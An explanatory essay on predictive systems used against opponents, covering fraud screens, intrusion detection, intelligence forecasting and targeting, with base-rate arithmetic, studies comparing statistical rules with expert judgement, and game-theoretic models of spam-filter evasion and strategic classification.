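# Explanation, Uncertainty Estimates and Human Review for Predictive Systems Used Against Opponents

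## Acting on a prediction that someone wants to be wrong

A predictive system is a model that turns data about a case into a score, label or recommendation that someone acts on. Banks use these systems to identify payments that look fraudulent, which they then hold. Network operators use them to scan traffic and files for intruders and malware. Intelligence services use them to forecast what a foreign government or an armed group will do, and armed forces use them to pick out people, vehicles and buildings as possible targets. Chatbots get more public attention, but predictive systems still dominated industrial uses of AI in March 2025, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

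In all four uses, someone gains if the prediction is wrong and can change the data the system receives. A setting with both properties is adversarial, and the person or organisation that gains is the opponent. A trader who has bet against a weather forecast is not an opponent, because the trader can't change the barometer readings. A customer who moves abroad is not an opponent either, because the move changes the data the bank's system receives but the customer doesn't gain from a wrong prediction.

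The problem is older than machine learning. In September 1940 the mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to American war research, and he spent the next few years working on an "anti-aircraft predictor", a device to compute where an enemy aircraft would be a moment later so that gunners could aim there. Najafi and Galison (2003) note in *The Ontology of the Enemy* that the device's success depended partly on what kind of enemy Wiener imagined in the cockpit.

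### From past cases to an alert

Most current systems learn from labelled examples. For payments, an example is a past transaction (amount, time, device, payee) plus a label recording whether it turned out to be fraud. The Perceptron, an image classifier that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957, shows the mechanism in its simplest form. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and picks one class if the sum is positive and the other if it isn't. When it gets an example wrong, it adjusts the coefficients slightly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats this as an early instance of the optimisation method that still trains modern models. The procedure doesn't require anyone to know why a given input goes along with fraud.

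After training a model, the developers test it by measuring how often it is right on cases it hasn't seen. The textbook explicitly assumes that these new cases come from the same process as the old ones. A good test result is therefore evidence of accuracy only on further cases from that process.

The system usually outputs a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which it raises an alert or blocks the payment. Any threshold can produce false alarms, which flag honest payments, and misses, which let fraudulent ones through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

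Where to put it depends on what each error costs. Suppose the score is the probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the payment then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm), and passing it has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of a miss). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

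The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts the average value of a fraudulent card payment in the European Economic Area at €76 in 2024. If a miss costs that much and a false alarm costs €4 in staff time and annoyance (an invented figure), the threshold for holding a payment is a 4/80, or 5%, probability of fraud. The bank should then hold a payment even if it is nineteen times more likely to be honest than fraudulent. If a false alarm were instead nineteen times worse than a miss, the threshold would be 95%. No dataset contains the ratio between the two harms, so for a military target, somebody has to decide how much worse it is to strike the wrong building than to leave the right one standing.

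Training the model on a batch with extra fraud, instead of using the threshold rule, may do little to account for the costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing the balance of examples has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian methods produce. The threshold rule, however, works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 5% of the payments given a 5% probability of fraud must turn out to be fraudulent.

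### A payment screen with invented numbers

In an example with figures invented for easy arithmetic, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its screen catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

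Of the 10,890 alerts, 900 (8.3%) are fraud. If a person spends three minutes on each alert, review takes about 545 hours a day, which requires about 68 people working eight hours each.

Only 8.3% of the screen's alerts are true, a lower figure than most people expect from a screen that is "90% accurate" on fraud and "99% accurate" on honest payments. They overlook the base rate, the share of fraud among all payments. Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate on honest payments produces far more false alerts than true ones. Catching all 1,000 frauds would therefore raise the share of true alerts only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

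In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated what share of a computer security system's alarms would be real. He assumed a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share would fall to 58%. With perfect detection but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would be about 2%. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs are assumptions, but the base rate would have to be very different to change the conclusion that a useful detector needs a very low false-alarm rate.

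Fraud is rarer in real payments than in the invented bank. The EBA and ECB count about 17.06 million fraudulent card payments among 111.05 billion in 2024, or 0.015%. For remote card payments, mostly online purchases, the rate was 0.068%. At the remote rate, 5.8% of the same screen's alerts would be fraud, and at the overall rate, 1.3% would be. These figures cover payments that went through, so fraud is presumably somewhat more common among the attempted payments that a screen checks.

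On the costs used above, a screen is worth running even when eleven out of twelve alerts are false, because the 900 catches save €68,400 a day and the 9,990 false alarms cost €39,960. This calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the person reading them. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar workplaces. He took them to suggest that most people would have lost faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. That is an extrapolation from other jobs, but if it is roughly right, a screen that passes the cost calculation can still be useless because its reviewers have stopped looking. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all, in which the operator waits for a time before responding to a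 signal.

### Chance, drift and an opponent

A bank records a missed fraud the same way whatever caused it, but different causes need different remedies. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes a 1950 passage in which Wiener described the underlying distinction in theological terms. He treated disorganisation as the devil that the scientist plays against, and asked whether it is Augustinian, the mere absence of order, or Manichaean, a force that works against order.

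The most obvious source of error is chance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates it with the task of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. No rule based on ring count makes fewer errors than guessing "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. Even this rule is often wrong, because males and females have nearly the same numbers of rings. Testing on new cases measures this kind of error well. The 10% of fraud that the hypothetical screen misses is, at first, error of this kind.

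Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built and tested on and the cases it is now used on. It can happen without anyone trying to deceive the model, as when more customers start shopping online. According to the EBA and ECB, remote purchases rose from 22% of the value of European card payments in the first half of 2022 to 28% in the second half of 2024. A model trained on the earlier payments would be applied to a different mix in the later ones. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data.

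An opponent's deliberate changes also shift the distribution, but they depend on the system itself. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early formal treatment of the problem, uses this dependence to distinguish it from drift. Methods for handling drift let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier. Retraining lets a classifier catch up with drift, but an opponent can respond by working around the retrained classifier.

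European payment data seem to show an example of this. EU rules brought in strong customer authentication, which makes payers prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. A fraudster can get past it by persuading the real customer to send the money. Such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024, while the total value rose by 24% to €2.5 billion. These figures imply that manipulation accounted for the whole increase and that other kinds of transfer fraud were flat or slightly down. In its press release, the EBA (2025) concludes that authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for and that fraudsters are adapting. The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, since they cover only three years and the two authorities that published them advise caution about trends.

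This is hard for a payment screen to detect, because the genuine customer is using her own phone and password. Suppose half of the invented bank's fraudsters switch to manipulation and the screen catches only 20% of those payments. It now stops 550 frauds a day instead of 900, and misses rise from 100 to 450. Alerts fall by only about 3%, from 10,890 to 10,540. A manager watching the workload would probably put that down to a quiet day, and the bank would discover the failure only when customers complained.

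The research literature usually treats these causes separately. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy covers deliberate attacks and leaves out ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy. That is sensible for a catalogue of attacks, but a bank or an army has to deal with all the causes at once and often can't tell them apart.

### How the four uses differ

Payments are the easy case for learning, because there are billions of them and because defrauded customers usually notice.

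Intrusion detection has plenty of data too, but a successful intruder may never be discovered, so some of the "innocent" examples are mislabelled attacks. Axelsson describes two basic designs. Signature detection looks for known patterns of attack and tends to miss new ones. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. It can catch a new attack, but a patient attacker can train it to treat his activity as normal.

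Data about combat and war are limited, and deception skews some of what forecasters have on an adversary, according to a study of decision-support systems for commanders by CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University. These systems are software that analyses information and recommends actions to a person who formally decides. CSET also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models don't exist. In its view, no system can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do.

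Targeting combines that scarcity with an irreversible action. Dalvi and colleagues listed aerial surveillance among the adversarial domains because targets acquire ever better camouflage. Feedback is also poor because a strike may destroy the evidence that it hit the wrong target, whereas a bank that wrongly holds a payment hears from the customer within hours.

### Three checks before action

Designers and regulators hope to catch such errors before anyone acts on them, mostly by using explanations, uncertainty estimates and human review.

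An explanation gives reasons that someone can check. For a held payment, it might list a new device, a first transfer to this payee and an amount just under the daily limit. The reviewer can verify each item and judge whether together they suggest fraud. Some explanations come from an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Others are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterward and which may not match what the model computed. When a system is used against an opponent, people hope explanations will expose proxy features, inputs that go along with the outcome without causing it. If the screen relies on the hour of the night, a fraudster can steal the same amount by paying at noon.

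An uncertainty estimate is supposed to show when not to rely on a system's output. A system that has one can abstain, which means handing a case to a person instead of answering it. But the estimate comes from past cases, just as the score does, so a fraudster who has made a payment look ordinary may also have lowered the estimated uncertainty.

In human review, a person examines the prediction and can reject it before anyone acts on it. The reviewer should bring knowledge that the data lack, and someone is then answerable for the decision. How much knowledge the reviewer adds depends on what they can do in the time available. Three minutes is enough to phone a customer, but a reviewer who only rereads the model's inputs adds much less. CSET holds that human judgement remains necessary with military systems, but warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is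 wrong. Its remedies include examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of the units that use the software.

The safeguards also compete for reviewers' time. If reading an explanation adds one minute per alert, the invented bank needs about 23 more reviewers. If people review only the alerts, they never see the 100 frauds among the 989,110 payments that the screen passed, and fraudsters want their payments to be in that group. Checking those payments as well, at three minutes each, would take more than 6,000 people. Abstention could send only the doubtful ones to a person, provided the system can identify them. In targeting, by contrast, review before a strike directly addresses false alarms, the errors that kill the wrong people, though an opponent who sets out decoys is also trying to cause false alarms.

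## Comparisons of statistical rules with expert judgement

A reviewer who only rereads a predictive system's inputs is repeating the system's prediction task by hand. For more than seventy years, psychologists have measured how well people do this task. They have an expert and a statistical rule predict the outcomes of the same past cases, then check which predictions are more accurate. The rule usually does at least as well as the expert, though its advantage is often small. Understanding why also helps identify what a human reviewer can still add.

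### The same cases, predicted twice

The psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction "clinical" if an expert weighed the information mentally and "statistical" if a formula or table did. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods. In all but one, the statistical method equalled or beat the experts, even though many of the formulas were crude and several of the clinicians had extra information. Meehl judged that the experts did better in the remaining study, but a later check of its statistics changed the result to a tie.

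*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They substantially outperformed clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians substantially outperformed them in 6% to 16%. In roughly half the studies, the two were therefore close. Meehl put the result more strongly in a later preface, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, where he counted no more than 5% of the 136 studies in the clinician's favour. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports only a "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. These results don't justify the popular claim that algorithms far outperform experts,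 but a formula that only matches a psychologist is still useful because it costs less.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the Perceptron does, to see how much the choice of weights matters. He called a model "proper" if its weights were chosen to fit known outcomes as closely as possible, and "improper" if they were chosen any other way. One of his examples used 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated a few years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones (0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement), although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 students. A proper model with three inputs (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college)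 reached 0.38. Putting the three inputs on a common scale and adding them with equal weights reached 0.48.

The same pattern appears across the five studies that Dawes set side by side. The figures are correlations between predictions and outcomes.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
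| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges at Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges at Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse, in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

To build a "model of the judges", researchers fit a linear formula to a judge's past judgements, without looking at the outcomes, and use the formula in the judge's place. In every row, these models did better than the judges they were based on. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, fixing only the direction of each input, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. On average, those formulas did about as well as the models of the judges. The exact weights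 therefore hardly matter, as long as someone has picked sensible inputs and knows whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

Fitted weights beat equal weights only in the first row, where researchers had 861 patients and 11 test scores. In the studies of grades, they had 90 students and 10 inputs. Dawes says that fitting needs about 15 or 20 cases per input before it beats equal weights. A bank with millions of labelled payments easily meets that requirement.

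Experts supply the inputs to a statistical rule, but they can be bad at combining those inputs themselves. Dawes cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula using the features the same doctors had coded did.

Only five of 29 clinicians who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis did better than equal weights, and none did better than the proper model, which counts against the frequent objection that the studies used the wrong experts. Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of modelling the judge, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74% right on average, and the models of them got 72%. Another researcher then rescaled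 the financial ratios, which had very skewed distributions, and found that 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

A more complicated rule isn't necessarily better. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 undisclosed variables. Yet according to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This contradicts the claim that algorithms always predict better than people, but it fits Dawes's results quite well. If a few sensible inputs provide most of the achievable accuracy, another hundred may add very little.

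### The lens model and the broken leg

It seems odd that a formula fitted to a person's judgements should outdo the person. The lens model explains how it happens. The psychologist Egon Brunswik supplied the picture, in which the recorded inputs, or cues, stand like a lens between an outcome and someone's judgement of it. Later researchers turned the picture into an equation. They fit one linear formula that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judgement from the same cues. Then

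achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

- **Achievement** is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula for them. It measures how predictable the world is from these cues.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the judgements and the formula for them. It measures how consistently the judge applies a policy.
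- **G** is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
- **C** is the correlation between the two leftovers: the part of the outcome that its formula misses and the part of the judgement that its formula misses.

The equation follows from splitting both the outcome and the judgement into a formula part and a leftover. The leftovers have no linear relation to the cues, so neither correlates with either formula part. That leaves two covariances to add, one between the formula parts and one between the leftovers. If outcomes and judgements both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the leftovers have √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Each covariance is the correlation between the two parts multiplied by their standard deviations, which gives the equation's two terms.

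With hypothetical values of G = 0.9, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0, the judge's achievement is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.38. A model of the judge applies the same policy with perfect consistency, so Rs rises to 1 and achievement rises to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The best linear formula for the outcome would reach 0.60. This judge loses 0.06 by weighting the cues imperfectly and another 0.16 by applying those weights inconsistently. Tiredness, the order of the cases or an irrelevant detail in the file could cause this inconsistency.

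A judge can recover some of this loss through C, which is positive when his departures from his usual policy reflect something real that the formula misses. With the other values unchanged, the judge needs a C of about 0.28 to match the model of himself and about 0.39 to match the best formula.

Meehl's broken-leg case is an example of such a departure. A formula gives a high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows him has heard that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, because it has no input for broken legs and the injury is certain and makes the trip very unlikely. The biographical article *Paul Meehl* recounts that Meehl nevertheless thought mental health professionals rarely have such clear contrary information, and so should rarely set aside a valid formula.

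A payment reviewer can look for a broken leg by phoning the customer. The equation also implies that a reviewer can be useful without being better than the system. If C is 0.28, the judge alone is only as accurate as the model of himself. But the best weighted combination of the outcome formula and the judge's residual, the part of his predictions that the model of him doesn't explain, would correlate 0.64 with the outcome, which is higher than either does alone. Getting that gain requires keeping the reviewer's outside knowledge and discarding the reviewer's reweighting of the inputs, which is difficult because a reviewer's judgement mixes the two.

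A positive C can come from outside knowledge or from a valid nonlinear pattern that the judge notices in the recorded cues, such as a new device mattering only when the payee is also new. A more flexible model could learn that pattern from enough data. As the model gets better at using the recorded cues, the reviewer's contribution depends more on facts those cues don't include.

Reviewers can also mistake ordinary cases for broken legs. Dawes recounts that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula for telling neurosis from psychosis, which had beaten every clinician tested against it, and dropped it because it made "obvious errors". It presumably did, but the clinicians who took over again made more errors, and theirs were less obvious. Only records of systems in use can show whether reviewers save their overrides, meaning decisions to act against a system's recommendation, for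 real broken legs.

### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Judges in the United States decide millions of times a year whether an arrested defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. They are supposed to base the decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges with a machine-learning model, using about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. In a simulation reported in the 2018 version, letting the model choose whom to jail cut missed court appearances, the main measure of crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

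These figures are harder to interpret than the ones Dawes collected, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have skipped his court date if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that human decisions often determine whether anyone observes the true outcome. Missing outcomes also help hide failures once a system is in use. They can bias a model because judges don't jail people at random. A judge may have watched a defendant threaten a witness in the courtroom, which is a kind of broken leg. If so, the jailed defendants are riskier than released defendants with identical files, and a model that learns only from the released ones will underestimate the risk of those in jail.

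Kleinberg and colleagues solved part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The model then picks ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are on record, which allows a fair comparison with the strict judge's 80. This method can test jailing more people, but not releasing someone whom even the lenient judge jailed. For that, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files, and then check how much the gains shrank if the jailed defendants were riskier.

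The simulated gains therefore rest partly on an assumption, though the leniency comparison strongly suggests that some of the advantage is real. Statisticians are still working on the problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods from Ben-Michael and colleagues that improve on the usual rules of thumb for evaluating systems with such data.

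Judges may also have aims that the model leaves out. If a judge releases a risky defendant because he has children to look after, the researchers would count that as an error, but the judge might not. This objection has less force against another of their findings. They trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal, which is a sign of low Rs.

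### When to expect skill, and from whom

Some experts have very good judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had long studied the skilled intuition of people like fire commanders, tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment has stable regularities and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

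Statistical rules have their own requirements, which Kahneman and Klein list as adequate inputs, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the rule obsolete. Rules have the clearest advantage over people when regularities are real but weak, because people have trouble detecting such regularities and even more trouble applying them consistently.

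Payment fraud meets all of these conditions except stability, because fraudsters have a strong incentive to change conditions until the rule is obsolete. Meeting the other conditions helps reviewers as well as models. Targeting in war is worse on every condition, for both people and rules. Scarce cases and poor feedback undermine the officer's intuition as well as the rule, so a weak rule is not evidence that the officer's intuition is better.

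Experts can forecast well in strategic intelligence, even though it also looks like a hard field for them because events are often one-offs and outcomes may not be known for years. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and got surprisingly good results. The analysts were very good at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and their probabilities were well calibrated. They erred mostly by being underconfident, and a simple adjustment that moved the probabilities away from 50% removed much of that underconfidence. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

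Mandel and Barnes's study is evidence that analysts can forecast well, but it doesn't show that they can beat a statistical rule, because no model was run on the same questions. Some of the questions were also easy. The governments that such analysts study do try to hide their plans, so these forecasts come closer to an adversarial setting than graduate admissions do. But those governments presumably couldn't read the forecasts and act to defeat them.

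### AI forecasters in 2026

For a long time nobody could write a rule for questions like these, because each one needs different information. Systems that use large language models now attempt them by reading the news and reasoning about it much as a human forecaster would. Tournaments compare these systems with people on events that haven't happened yet, so neither could have seen the answers.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One developer in Texas built the winning bot, laertes, in under 150 hours. The second-placed system, from the London startup Mantic, also beat every human contestant, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic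 raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). This was a quick change from the previous Cup, in spring, when a bot that ran a general-purpose Claude model with a news search came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. De Neufville now thinks language models are close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with one of the forecasting companies, so he has a stake in the answer, but he didn't exaggerate the models' abilities when he had the opportunity to before.

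The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and comparisons with stronger forecasters come out nearer to a tie. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that it couldn't statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments. But it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. However, four of the ten professionals beat every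 individual bot.

On this evidence, AI forecasters seem about as good as the best people on questions that resolve within months. The Cup covers only four months, and nobody has had capable AI forecasters for long enough to test them properly over years. Its questions covered topics such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. An intelligence service would face a further problem, because a foreign government that knew about the system could plant stories for it to read. A good score on oil prices is weak evidence of how well the system would handle planted stories.

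### Accuracy without an account of why

Most of the statistical rules that outperform experts come with no theory of why they work. The statistician Leo Breiman thought this was fine, and that believing otherwise had hurt his profession. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he described one culture that assumes a particular mechanism behind the data and estimates its details, and another that treats the mechanism as unknown and looks for whatever predicts well on new cases. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first. Breiman argued that accuracy on new cases should come first, because a model that predicts badly is an unreliable source of conclusions about nature, however clear it looks.

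He also pointed out that many different models can fit the same data about equally well but differ in which inputs matter. Dawes's random weights are a simple example. This multiplicity is a problem for anyone who wants to require explanations, because an equally accurate model might have led to a different explanation.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, took nearly the opposite view of the same practice in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019). He uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people incur when they use something that works before they know why it works. This has always happened in medicine, where patients took aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked. Zittrain worries that machine learning creates intellectual debt on a much larger scale. Without a theory, nobody can predict where a system will fail, systems start to use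 each other's outputs as inputs, and someone may deliberately craft inputs that fool them.

The disagreement is largely about whether new cases will come from the same process as the old ones. If they do, Breiman's test measures what matters, and the missing theory does little harm. David Cox, another statistician, objected in a published reply to Breiman that people often need predictions under conditions quite different from those that produced the data. Opponents deliberately create such conditions. Zittrain's aspirin example somewhat understates the problem, because a headache doesn't adapt to the pill.

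Past cases seldom include an opponent who knew of the rule, often because researchers built the rule from those cases afterwards. New York defendants in 2008 had an interest in looking harmless, but they couldn't tailor their behaviour to a model that didn't exist. Similarly, assets divided by liabilities sorted 80% of the loan officers' firms correctly when no bank was known to lend on that ratio alone. If a bank did, a struggling firm with assets of 120 and liabilities of 100 (invented figures) could use 50 of its cash to pay bills the day before the bank looked. This would raise its ratio from 1.2 to 1.4 without improving its prospects.

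Dawes found that the weights in a linear rule hardly matter, but this holds only while each input points in the right direction. Opponents have a motive to change that direction, so the finding doesn't help against them. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs each have a correlation of 0.3 with fraud, an invented figure. Weighting them equally gives a score with a correlation of 0.42, and doubling one weight lowers it only to 0.40. If fraudsters learn the rule and reverse one input's correlation with fraud, the equal-weight score's correlation drops to zero.

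One instrument in these comparisons, the MMPI personality test in the first row of Dawes's table, did have to deal with the fact that some of those who take it play down their symptoms. Meehl and his colleague Hathaway noticed that high scores on one of its scales went along with this denial, so they used that scale to correct some of the others. They could do so because they had test results from people who were already being defensive, whereas the developers of a payment screen have no examples of a trick that fraudsters haven't tried yet.

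## Theory: how an opponent makes a good predictor fail

Economists faced the problem of an adapting opponent long before machine learning, because people also adapt to policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. In 1976 Robert Lucas explained why such regularities collapse, in what economists call the Lucas critique. People base their choices partly on the policy they face, so a new policy changes the behaviour that produced the old statistics. Related ideas about forecasts that change what they forecast date back to 1928, according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026).

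The same argument applies to a payment screen once fraudsters learn what it checks for. But the bank can't work out from Goodhart's law how much accuracy it will lose, or whether it can plan for the loss. To answer those questions, computer scientists had to specify what the opponent wants, what he knows and how much money or effort each change takes.

### A spam filter and a spammer

Dalvi and colleagues modelled a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier first trains a spam filter on unaltered email. Adversary then alters his spam to get it past the filter, and Classifier adapts. Honest senders change nothing. Each player knows the other's costs and gains. Adversary also knows the filter, but he assumes that Classifier hasn't anticipated him.

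The filter treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Words more common in spam raise an email's score, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than he gains from delivery.

One test used 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word he added, so he could add about 20 words per message. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in their original form. After the spammer added words, without removing any, it missed all 481.

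Classifier responds by working backwards from each incoming email, adding up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised as that email. This new filter missed only 93 spam messages, and its false alarms fell from two to zero. The false alarms disappeared because a spammer who disguises his messages rarely sends an undisguised one, so an email that looks like ordinary spam is more likely to be legitimate.

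This recovery depends on giving the filter the exact penalty the spammer incurs for each change to a message, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice. When they ran the game for more rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that spammers add to look legitimate become signs of spam, so spammers drop them, and the words then become signs of legitimate mail again.

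The assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly is also unrealistic, as Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning*. But they found efficient ways for an attacker to reverse engineer filters that add up weighted inputs, so hiding such a filter may only delay him.

### A rule that everyone can read

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that everyone can alter their data, including people who deserve to pass. Its example is a school that notices children from homes with many books do better. If the school selects students on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

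The players are Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first by publishing a rule and committing to it. Contestant reads the rule and changes his data if passing is worth more than the change costs. Both know the costs. Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original data. In the more realistic version of the game, it can learn only from a sample of labelled examples.

Suppose a payment company scores merchants from 0 to 100, and those who would score at least 60 without faking deserve an account. There is one merchant at each whole-number score. An account is worth 10 to any merchant, each point of faking costs 1, and merchants will fake if they at least break even. If the company requires a score of 60, the merchants from 50 to 59 fake enough points to pass. Raising the requirement to 70 stops them, because even the merchant at 59 would have to spend 11. But the deserving merchants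 from 60 to 69 now have to fake to get an account.

| Bar | Undeserving merchants who pass | Deserving merchants who fail | Amount deserving merchants spend on faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 | 55 |

The company makes no errors if it sets the bar at 70, which is the true cut-off plus the most anyone will pay to fake. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves a general version of this for linear rules. Merchants spend 55 in total on faking whether the bar is 60 or 70, but raising it to 70 shifts that spending from the undeserving merchants to the deserving ones.

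In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for a broad class of costs. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary best rule also imposes a higher cost on people who deserve to pass. They suggest that institutions should usually choose a bar between the two extremes, such as 65 in the example. They also show that disadvantaged groups can bear more of the cost. If each point costs small merchants 2, they can afford only five points, so a bar of 70 shuts out deserving merchants who score 60 to 64.

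Whether Jury can find the best rule depends on the form of the costs. The easy case is one in which every state has a price, and moving from one state to another costs the difference:

cost of moving from *x* to *y* = max{0, price(*y*) − price(*x*)}.

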